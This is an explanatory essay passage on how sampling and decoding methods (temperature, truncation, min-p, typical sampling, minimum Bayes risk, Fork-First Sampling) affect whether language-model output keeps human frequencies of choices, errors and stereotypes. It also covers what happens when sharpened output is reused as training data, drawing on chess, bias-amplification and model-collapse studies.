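Some tendencies in move choice survive greedy decoding. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's choices with those of Leela, a strong program that learned by playing against itself. Maia favored captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, as human players are thought to. But it did not show a human reluctance to move pieces backwards, and favoring captures isn't always a mistake.

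### Is training or decoding responsible for the missing blunders?

*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports that a more recent chess model systematically underpredicts blunders. The paper attributes this to training on human games, where blunders are rare and so get little weight in the loss. But as the nurse example showed, the loss is lowest when the model gives rare options their true frequency. A model can do that and still underpredict blunders if researchers look only at its most probable move, which is rarely a blunder.

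Dziwniel and Lu (2026) provide evidence in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* that training alone doesn't remove blunders. They trained a network on human games that included the players' remaining time, and drew its moves by plain sampling. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%.

A second version, which didn't have the clock as an input, blundered only 9.5% of the time in the same positions. It couldn't distinguish hurried players from relaxed ones, so it learned an average of their behaviour. It played worse than people with plenty of time and better than people in a hurry. As with the meeting announcements, plain sampling preserves the human error rate in a particular situation only if the model has the relevant information.

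Researchers could measure the effect of decoding more directly by running the same model with and without sharpening and counting the blunders. Maia's successor, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, would make this easy because it lets users set the temperature, with 0 for greedy decoding. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3's most probable move matches the human one 57.1% of the time, so greedy decoding would change about 43% of the human moves in the positions tested. Many of those changes would swap one good move for another, so the figure doesn't indicate how many mistakes greedy decoding would remove.

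### Do people share their moral failures?

People who debate the safety of imitation worry more about cruelty, dishonesty and indifference than about chess blunders. Some of these failures are probably rare or scattered, like a threat in reply to a rude email, and greedy decoding would remove them. Lapses caused by tiredness or anger may often be scattered in this way, because people lose their tempers in many different ways.

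In other situations, the failure is the most common choice. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give another person what they were told were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. When two other apparent participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. A greedy imitator would always give the strongest shock if it copied the first group and never if it copied the second. Historians and psychologists dispute how many participants believed the shocks were real, but the contrast shows that a change in the situation can turn a minority failure into a majority one.

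People are more likely to share failures that have a common cause. People who grow up in the same culture learn many of the same prejudices, and people with the same interests are tempted to ignore the same victims. Many people share the biases behind GPT-2's pronoun stereotypes and the hiring managers' preference for attractive candidates. This suggests that sharpening removes impulsive acts better than it removes prejudice or indifference.

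There is little evidence for this, because nobody seems to have counted moral failures the way chess blunders have been counted. Surveys and experiments measure how often people do particular things, but each covers only a few situations. A general estimate would also require data on how often each situation occurs, because in the example with ten situations, those frequencies determined whether greedy decoding raised or lowered the total.

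Judging whether sharpening removes errors requires agreement about what counts as an error. Chess players agree on what it means to win, so a program can show that the most popular move is wrong. No program can settle a moral disagreement this way. Condorcet's argument for majorities depends on each voter being more likely to be right than wrong, which is often in dispute. Suppose a model learned from a society in which 80% of writers defended slavery. With plain sampling, the model would condemn slavery in about a fifth of its answers on the subject, while with greedy decoding it would always defend it.

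A majority can also be wrong because a vote ignores how much each person has at stake. If 60% of a town's residents would mildly enjoy loud music in the square at night and it would keep the other 40% awake, greedy decoding would always recommend the music. Plain sampling wouldn't solve this, since it would still recommend the music 60% of the time, but the objection would sometimes appear in the output.

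## What happens when sharpened output becomes training data

Low-temperature decoding doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so setting the temperature back to 1 undoes the sharpening. This no longer works once a later model trains on the sharpened output. The later model learns the sharpened frequencies as if people had produced them, so sampling from it at temperature 1 reproduces those frequencies instead of the human ones. If its output is also sharpened and used for training, the distortion can grow with each generation.

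As early as 2011, Google researchers marked their translation system's output to keep it out of future training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyzes how much training on model output can amplify biases in a dataset.

### Nurses and doctors

Their example is a set of photographs of women who work in healthcare. The set has twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the photographs shows which is which. A model that labels new photographs by plain sampling calls two thirds of the women nurses, so adding its labels to the training data leaves the proportions unchanged. A model that always picks the most probable label calls all of them nurses, so every doctor it labels enters the data as a nurse.

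Milder sharpening gets to the same place more slowly. Each round at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so after r rounds

odds = (original odds)^(1/T^r)

if each model learns only from the previous model's output and learns it perfectly. Ten rounds at a temperature of 0.9 therefore have the same effect as one round at 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The share of nurses rises from 67% to 88%, although a single round at 0.9 raises it only to 68%.

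New human data can stop this drift. In Taori and Hashimoto's model of the loop, the training set keeps everything it has ever contained, and each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model. The table shows the percentage of women that the model labels as nurses, at first and in the long run, if it always learns its data perfectly:

| Temperature | First model | Long run, half of new data model-made | Long run, 80% model-made |
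|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 70 | 78 |
| 0.7 | 73 | 82 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 95 | 99 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With greedy decoding, the labels can't get worse after the first round, but the training data still can. If 80% of new data is model-generated, the share of nurses in the data rises towards 93%, so even plain sampling from a later model would produce far too many nurses.

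### A limit on the amplification

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the loop has a limit if each model stays close to its training data. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can be more biased than the data it learned from. Then, after any number of rounds,

total amplification ≤ ((m + k)/m) × δ

One round of sharpening can shift an option's share by at most δ. If 80% of each round's training data is model-made, such as 4,000 model-made examples and 1,000 human ones, then 80% of that shift passes into the next model's data, 80% of what carried over passes to the model after that, and so on. The total shift is therefore at most δ × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5δ. The factor of 5 is the total number of examples divided by the number of human ones (5,000/1,000). If half the data is model-made, the factor is 2. At a temperature of 0.9, one round can raise the share of either of two options by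 at most 2.4 percentage points, so with 80% model-made data the limit is 12 points, close to the 11-point rise in the table.

If people add no new data, m is 0 and the formula gives no limit.

The theorem assumes a calibrated learner, meaning that δ is small for the original data set and for every data set the loop might produce. Plain sampling from an accurate model meets this condition, but greedy decoding gives a δ of almost 50 points in the earlier 51/49 example, which makes the limit useless. The theorem also assumes that δ doesn't grow with the size of the data set.

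Another assumption, which may be wrong, is that people keep producing data at their original frequencies. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If people's own choices move towards the model's, new human data no longer moves later models back towards the original frequencies. The paper concludes that biases compound from one generation of models to the next, but the hiring experiments show only that bias passes from model to person.

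### The 2022 experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on the kind of photograph labelling that Zhao and colleagues had studied, starting with 20,000 photographs and adding 5,000 per round. In activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the original data, or about 70% overall, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50% model-labelled data. In activities where women had made up 20% to 40% of the people, their share fell below 10%.

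Of the 27-point increase, 20 points were there before any feedback. With δ already at 20 points, the theorem's upper bound on the rise was 100 points, so it gave no protection here.

Choosing the top label did much less damage in a simpler task, recognising objects in small pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model-made data, the share of pictures labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Taori and Hashimoto argue that this is because image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly tend to give varied labels to unclear pictures, in roughly the proportions found in the data, as if they were sampling.

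For text, they had GPT-2 complete sentences from the web for 13 rounds, with 80% model-made data. They counted quotation marks as a stand-in for repetition, because the repetitive completions were full of them, and used a classifier to detect toxic text:

| Method | Quotation marks per completion, first to last model | Toxic completions, first to last model |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 14.5% to 14.5% |
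| Beam search, width 10 | 2.5 to 5.7 | 14.5% to 11.5% |

Under beam search, quotation marks increased by more than the theorem's limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it, and beam search is not guaranteed to have a small δ in later rounds.

Toxicity, by contrast, fell. About 23% of the original data was toxic. The first models were already less toxic than people, and feedback under beam search reduced their toxicity further. This is expected if toxic completions are a minority that sharpening makes rarer. The loop can amplify a departure from human frequencies whether or not that departure is harmful.

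### How temperature and truncation affect later generations

The most direct comparison of decoding methods is by Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles (generation 0), then trained nine further generations, each on continuations written by the one before. The table shows how little the output repeats itself, on a scale where the human articles score 88.8:

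| Method | SmolLM2, generation 0 to 9 | GPT-2, generation 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90.8 to 91.6 | 94.9 to 99.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 83.0 to 24.4 | 87.8 to 25.1 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 82.6 to 57.4 | 84.6 to 70.2 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 87.4 to 47.4 | 92.3 to 86.7 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 6.8 to 2.9 | 16.8 to 10.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 7.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 0.7 |

A temperature of 0.9 is close to plain sampling in a single generation, but after ten generations at that setting, both models had lost about 70% of their diversity. Greedy decoding and beam search were worst from the start. Drayson and colleagues point out that Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their well-known experiments on this kind of decline, known as model collapse. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about systems that sample.

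Plain sampling worked well for SmolLM2 but not for GPT-2, whose high final score reflects incoherent text. On a separate 100-point measure of similarity to human writing, GPT-2 fell from 90 to 7, probably because each generation learns the stray tokens of the previous one and adds its own. These errors can build up even without sharpening.

In theory, truncation should do limited damage, because it soon stops removing options. With a top-p of 0.8, the first round in the opening nurse example removes "the" and "been", which raises "she" and "he" to a combined 82%. Because that exceeds 80%, the second round removes "they", leaving "she" at 71% and "he" at 29%. After that nothing changes, because "she" alone doesn't reach 80%.

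Real training can keep the process going. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small Qwen3 model answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers, five times over. They used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. Over four rounds, the entropy of its answers fell by 60%. They explain that plain sampling shouldn't cause any such trend, because the average push that training gives to the model's parameters is

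Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change, and the pushes from different samples cancel out.

Their training differed from this ideal in two ways: it truncated the samples, and it went through each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer. Without truncation, entropy fell by about 46%, and with a single pass over each answer it fell by about 21%. With both changes it stayed flat, though they ran that version only once. Truncation also made later truncation stricter. At the start, it left only one token to choose from in 73% of steps, because the top token had a probability of at least 95%. After five rounds, this was true of 90% of steps.

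The model's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the fifth of its answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%.

When models are repeatedly trained on plain samples from earlier models, a mistake keeps its original rate on average, but in any one training loop it may spread or vanish by chance. For example, if a mistake occurs once in 1,000 texts and a new model learns from 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it.

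Keeping the original human data helps much less at low temperatures. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) trained an older type of language model on three novels and added its own text to the training set in every round. The model's loss on other novels rose about 90 times as fast at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1. They added no new human text, so the three novels made up a shrinking share of the data. Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives no limit in that case. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators, uses a different kind of truncation, and adds fresh data in every generation. More fresh data made the collapse less severe but didn't prevent it, much as in the table of nurses and doctors.

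Reused random seeds may have caused some of the fastest collapses. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that popular software for running models, if given a fixed random seed, uses the same random draws for every text in a batch. Reusing the seed in each generation then favours the same words repeatedly. For one model, StableLM-3B, this cut the share of four-word phrases that were unique from 98% to 5% in three generations, while separate seeds kept it at nearly 100%. At a temperature of 0.7, the share fell slowly with either kind of seed, going from 99.5% to 93.2% in six generations with separate seeds. Liu and Han also used settings that discourage repetition, which may be why their decline was much milder than the one Drayson and colleagues measured at 0.9.

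Training on truncated output can also improve a model. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), models wrote better code after training on their own samples, drawn with a changed temperature and truncation. The paper attributes the improvement to removing unlikely tokens while keeping variety where several continuations made sense. This resembles the chess case, where the benefit also comes from removing scattered errors.

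### Stereotypes in repeated training

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested something close to the nurse example on a modern model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model was first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. It then rewrote the biographies at a temperature of 0.9, keeping the first 30 tokens of each, and was trained on the results. This rewriting and training was repeated for five rounds. After each round, the model read human-written biographies it had not trained on and chose between two professions for each person.

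The typical gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. In a control trained repeatedly on the human biographies, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. The model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start, and 43 points less often after five rounds. For professors, the gap in favour of men grew from 22 to 31 points.

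The trend was less steady in other versions of the experiment. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the overall gap rose to 18.8 points after two rounds but fell back to 13.5 after five. When each round started again from the same earlier model, the gap for nurses jumped between 8 and 49 points from one round to the next, so the figures for single professions are unreliable. Proskurina and colleagues ran the loop only at a temperature of 0.9, and without a run at 1, it isn't clear how much of the increase came from sharpening rather than from other effects of training a model on its own text.

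## Ways to keep human frequencies, and what they cost

The obvious way to keep human frequencies is to sample at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens. This is often good enough for short answers, but in long texts, tiny errors in the model's probabilities can add up until most outputs contain something no person would write.

### How a small tail spoils long texts

In the earlier calculation, the unreliable tail had 3% of the probability, but far less can cause trouble. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens that nobody would write at a given point, and a model gives each of them a probability of one in 50 million. Together they have a probability of 0.1%, and the chance of drawing at least one of them in 1,000 steps is

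1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Here is the chance of at least one bad token for other tails and lengths:

| Bad tokens per step | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

How much damage a stray token does depends on whether the model can recover from it, as people do after a typing error. La Rosa tested thirteen post-trained open models, and twelve kept their accuracy between temperatures of 0.7 and 1. At 1.3, six of the thirteen scored 17 to 38 points lower on MMLU-Pro than at 0.7. They lost points because they ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. In three of the six, the outputs that finished were about as accurate as greedy ones, which suggests that stray tokens derailed some outputs and left the rest unharmed.

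A small rise in temperature can do this much damage because it multiplies the tail's total probability. In the example with 50,000 bad tokens, suppose a single good token has the other 99.9%. A temperature of 1.3 raises the tail from 0.1% to 5.6%, while a temperature of 0.7 lowers it to about one in two million. A temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of a common mistake only from 60% to 64%, but over 20 such choices, that nearly quadruples the chance of making the mistake every time.

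La Rosa's results are encouraging for sampling at a temperature of 1, but they measure accuracy rather than human frequencies, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), models had to write 16,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the judged quality fell from about 5 out of 10 at the beginning to about 2.5 at the end, whichever truncation rule the researchers used. They attribute the decline to small sampling errors that accumulate. However, one of the rules typically kept a single token per step and another about 50, so stray tokens alone don't easily explain why the decline was so similar. Forcing a model to continue after it has run out of things to write may also lower the quality.

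### Truncation and the min-p dispute

Truncation removes the least likely tokens and leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. If 60% of people make a mistake and the other 40% all give the right answer, the mistake still appears 60% of the time with a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1. If only 3% make the mistake and the rest give the right answer, the right answer alone exceeds the 95% cutoff, so the mistake never appears. Truncation at a temperature of 1 therefore tends to keep common errors near their original rate but removes many rare errors, along with rare choices that aren't errors.

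These removals add up over a passage just as stray tokens do. It follows from a theorem in Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, that if a rule cuts off a share c of the probability at every step, its total variation distance from plain sampling after n steps is

1 − (1 − c)^n

Cutting off 1% of the probability at each step gives a distance of 63% after 100 tokens. This makes the output more like human writing if everything the rule removed was junk, but if some of it was unusual wording that people use, the rule has also removed human variety.

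Holtzman and colleagues found that, of the methods they tested, nucleus sampling produced text whose average probability under GPT-2 was closest to that of human text. This doesn't mean that it restored human frequencies. Stray tokens lower the average and removing rare human words raises it, so the two errors can cancel out.

A newer rule, min-p, sets its cut-off relative to the most probable token. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it as keeping every token with

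p(token) ≥ p_base × p(most probable token)

"Turning Up the Heat" recommends a p_base of 0.05 to 0.1. In the nurse example, a p_base of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 5%, so even "been" just stays in. At 0.2 the cut-off is 10%, which removes "been" and gives the same result as nucleus sampling at 0.9.

Min-p is strictest when the model is confident. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model has to complete a sentence about rainbows by naming what is refracted and dispersed. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, but a temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling then raises it only to 38.2%, because the flattened probabilities let many poor tokens into the nucleus. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and "light" gets 80.9%.

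They also tested the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the model Mistral 7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k | 30.6 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus (top-p) | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

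Top-k barely helped, probably because most steps in a calculation have only one or two sensible continuations and a fixed k lets in many more.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) disputes the claim that min-p is better than older methods. In a blog post of the same name, Schaeffer (2025) says the dispute began with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that selective reporting could make any sampling method look best.

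Part of the dispute is about human ratings of quality and diversity. The original analysis left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with the other two methods in twelve tests. After correcting for the number of tests, they found min-p significantly better in only one, at a temperature of 3. At a temperature of 1, min-p and plain sampling had almost the same ratings. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second study, but in that study min-p did better mainly at settings where every method scored worse than at a temperature of 1.

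Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six settings for each truncation rule. Min-p performed about as well as the others when each method got the same number of tries at finding its best settings. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts. A second run in the format they recommended gave similar results, with min-p ahead on two of twelve models.

This comparison lets each method use its best temperature, which may be a low one. Keeping human frequencies requires a temperature of 1, so the results at that temperature matter more. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, nucleus sampling and min-p each raised Mistral 7B's score by at least 10 points at a temperature of 1, while top-k made almost no difference. La Rosa found no gain above 3.3 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 on six models that perform well at higher temperatures, including a later version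 of Mistral 7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, which had already lost accuracy at a temperature of 1, min-p gained about 11 points. Truncation therefore seems worth the lost variety only for models that produce noticeable junk without it.

Small differences between truncation rules are hard to measure. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p and nucleus sampling on the same mathematics problems, using the same random draws for both wherever possible. By 1,024 tokens, the two methods had produced different texts in 94% of cases. But accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs of methods whose accuracy they compared. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference on the 2025 AIME problems would take about 210 answers per problem.

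### Typical sampling

Locally typical sampling is based on the observation that the most probable text is untypical, like the run of 100 heads. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy is the average surprise. The method keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the entropy, adding them until their probabilities sum to a chosen share. Aboulalaâ says it deliberately avoids the mode.

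In the nurse example, the entropy is 1.33. The surprise is 0.69 for "she", 1.61 for "he" and 1.90 for "they", so "he" is closest to the entropy. With a share of 0.2, the method keeps only "he", so it always writes that word, although just 20% of the writers did. With a share of 0.9, it keeps the same four words as nucleus sampling.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that typical sampling with a share of 0.2 excluded the most probable token in 8.8% of steps. In the creative writing tests in *XTC* (2026), which used Gemma 3 27B, typical and nucleus sampling with a share of 0.95 both produced less varied word pairs than sampling without truncation.

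The method that *XTC* proposes produced the most varied text in that test, but more varied text isn't necessarily closer to human frequencies. The method excludes the most probable tokens when several are plausible, so at its strongest setting it would never produce "she" in the nurse example.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a pool of plain samples and outputs the one that is most similar to the others on average:

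output = the sample s_i with the highest (1/n) × Σ u(s_i, s_j)

Here n is the number of samples and u measures the similarity of two texts. In the film example, 60% of people would not recommend the film, but they say so in three different ways. If u gives these three answers a high similarity score because they mean the same thing, the method picks one of them, whereas greedy decoding outputs "Yes".

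The method still gives one answer. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, each "10 cents" answer in a large pool matches about 60% of the samples, so the method outputs that mistake almost every time. It corrects for differences in wording but gives the majority's answer as consistently as greedy decoding does.

Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding because it uses samples that reflect the whole distribution. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether its output keeps the word frequencies of those samples. The output overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. They explain that a rare word appears in few samples, so a translation that contains it resembles the others less and is less likely to be chosen. Plain sampling had the most accurate word frequencies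 but produced the worst translations.

The similarity measure used in minimum Bayes risk decoding can add its own bias. From Danish to Esperanto, human translations averaged 11.9 tokens and plain samples 11.7. Minimum Bayes risk decoding averaged 10.6 with one measure and 12.5 with another.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is good at removing odd outputs that have little in common with the rest. Müller and Sennrich replaced some translations in the training data with untranslated copies of the source sentences. When about 10% were copies, beam search left around half of new sentences untranslated, because a copy has only one possible wording. Minimum Bayes risk decoding kept the share below 10%. But it did not outperform beam search on text similar to the training data, so it is mainly a safeguard against such failures.

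### Drawing the sensitive choice first

If only one choice needs the right frequencies, a program can make that choice before the model writes the rest. Fork-First Sampling, the remedy that Che and colleagues propose for diffusion language models, does this for the gender of a story's main character:

1. The model computes its probabilities for an entirely blank story.
2. The program finds the position near the beginning where a gendered pronoun is most probable, and reads off the shares of "she", "he" and "they" there.
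3. It draws one of the three at random, with either these shares or a target that the user sets.
4. It writes the pronoun in a suitable place, and the model fills in the rest with any decoding method.

When the target was the model's own shares, the slope between those shares and the shares in its stories was 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream, where 1 is an exact match. With the default method, LLaDA's slope was 1.80. Fluency rose by 0.45 points for LLaDA and 0.30 for Dream on a five-point scale, and each story took only about 2% more computation. The main character kept the chosen gender in at least 98% of stories. When the target was equal numbers of women and men, the result was at most 1.4 percentage points off.

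The method works even with greedy decoding, since it only needs to draw the pronoun at random. It also worked for opinions. When the program drew the letter of a survey answer this way, the answers matched the model's probabilities as closely as exact sampling would.

A simpler alternative is to draw the gender at random and state it in the prompt. This also kept the frequencies in both diffusion models, but it lowered fluency, and 3.4% of LLaDA's stories described the character's gender as unusual, compared with 0.3% by default. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, used the stated gender in 99.9% of its stories and described it as unusual in only 0.6%. For chatbots, this may be the easiest way to get the right frequencies when the choice is known in advance. The target frequencies can also come from a census or survey rather than the model's own estimates.

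Both methods require someone to know in advance which choice matters. A program that fixes the share of female managers leaves the managers' ages, accents and salaries to the ordinary decoding method, which may make the most common values even more common. Fork-First Sampling also works only for choices made in a single token, such as a pronoun or the letter of an answer.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

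Verbalized sampling prompts a model to write several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then having a program pick one at random using those probabilities. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model might write "10 cents, 60%" and "5 cents, 40%". The program would then output 10 cents, the wrong answer, 60% of the time, even if the model had written the list with greedy decoding.

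This method is only as accurate as the numbers the model states. The model writes them as text, and ordinary training doesn't make them match the probabilities it samples with, let alone human frequencies. Che and colleagues cite several studies in which the opinions a model reported differed from those it generated. A list of five answers also leaves out a mistake that one person in a thousand makes.

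In some versions of the prompt, such as one in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), the model has to list answers chosen at random from the full distribution. If a program then picks from that list using the stated probabilities, it counts the probabilities twice, because common answers are already more likely to be on the list. The paper also describes sampling a short plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then writing the answer at the default temperature. The higher temperature makes the plans more varied, but it also makes rare plans more common than they are in the model's own distribution.

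Tests of these prompts have mostly measured variety. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that asking for several answers at once gave more varied answers than sampling them separately, at similar quality. Asking the model to state probabilities as well may not add much variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared requests for many answers with and without probabilities on a set of simple questions. For lists of up to 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 84.3% with probabilities and 89.8% without. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored about the same either way. Neither study tested whether models gave each answer as often as people do.

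### Changing the model

Another approach is to reduce the model's errors so that plain sampling works better. The results of Cao and colleagues imply that more training data of the same kind does this slowly, especially for prose. Changes to post-training may be more practical. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ only in post-training, but in La Rosa's tests Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, half as many as Llama.

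Replacing some layers of a post-trained model with the corresponding layers from before post-training can also recover some of the variety that post-training removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested this in three model families. Answers to open-ended questions became more varied and most stayed correct, and the replacement still helped when the prompt asked for probabilities. Restoring variety may bring back some human frequencies, but the test didn't compare the answers with human ones.

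Developers can also train a model to produce a chosen distribution. To do this, they need reliable data on what people do and, as with Fork-First Sampling, must decide which distributions to correct.

### When human frequencies are worth keeping

Keeping human frequencies makes most sense when the output is meant to represent many people. A simulated survey is useless for measuring disagreement if every respondent gives the majority's answer. A program for training teachers needs simulated pupils who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong about as often as real pupils do and also make the rarer mistakes.

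Variety also matters when many people use the same model for creative work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared short stories and scientific hypotheses that people wrote alone with those they wrote with AI help. When people copied the AI's answers, variety across the group fell sharply. The model's most probable story might satisfy one user, but it becomes a problem for a magazine when a thousand users submit it. The stories need to vary, but their plots don't necessarily have to appear as often as they do in human stories.

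There is no reason to keep human frequencies in arithmetic. Someone who asks for the price of the ball wants the answer "5 cents", and a calibrated model would get it wrong 60% of the time. Sharpening would make this case worse, since greedy decoding would be wrong every time. It is better to train the model to get the answer right, or to have it use a calculator.

Many tasks need variety in some details and accuracy in others. In a story about a shopkeeper, the character's gender should vary between stories, but the change from a ten-dollar note should always be correct. One temperature for the whole text can't ensure both, so it makes sense to sample the gender separately and check the arithmetic.

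Keeping the human frequency of a stereotype is a choice. If people write "she" for nurses more often than the share of women in nursing would justify, a model that matches human frequencies repeats the exaggeration. The user could aim for the real share instead, or for equal numbers of women and men. Che and colleagues similarly say of their method that a model's belief describes what the model has learned, and that whether to reproduce it depends on the purpose and on whom the result could harm.
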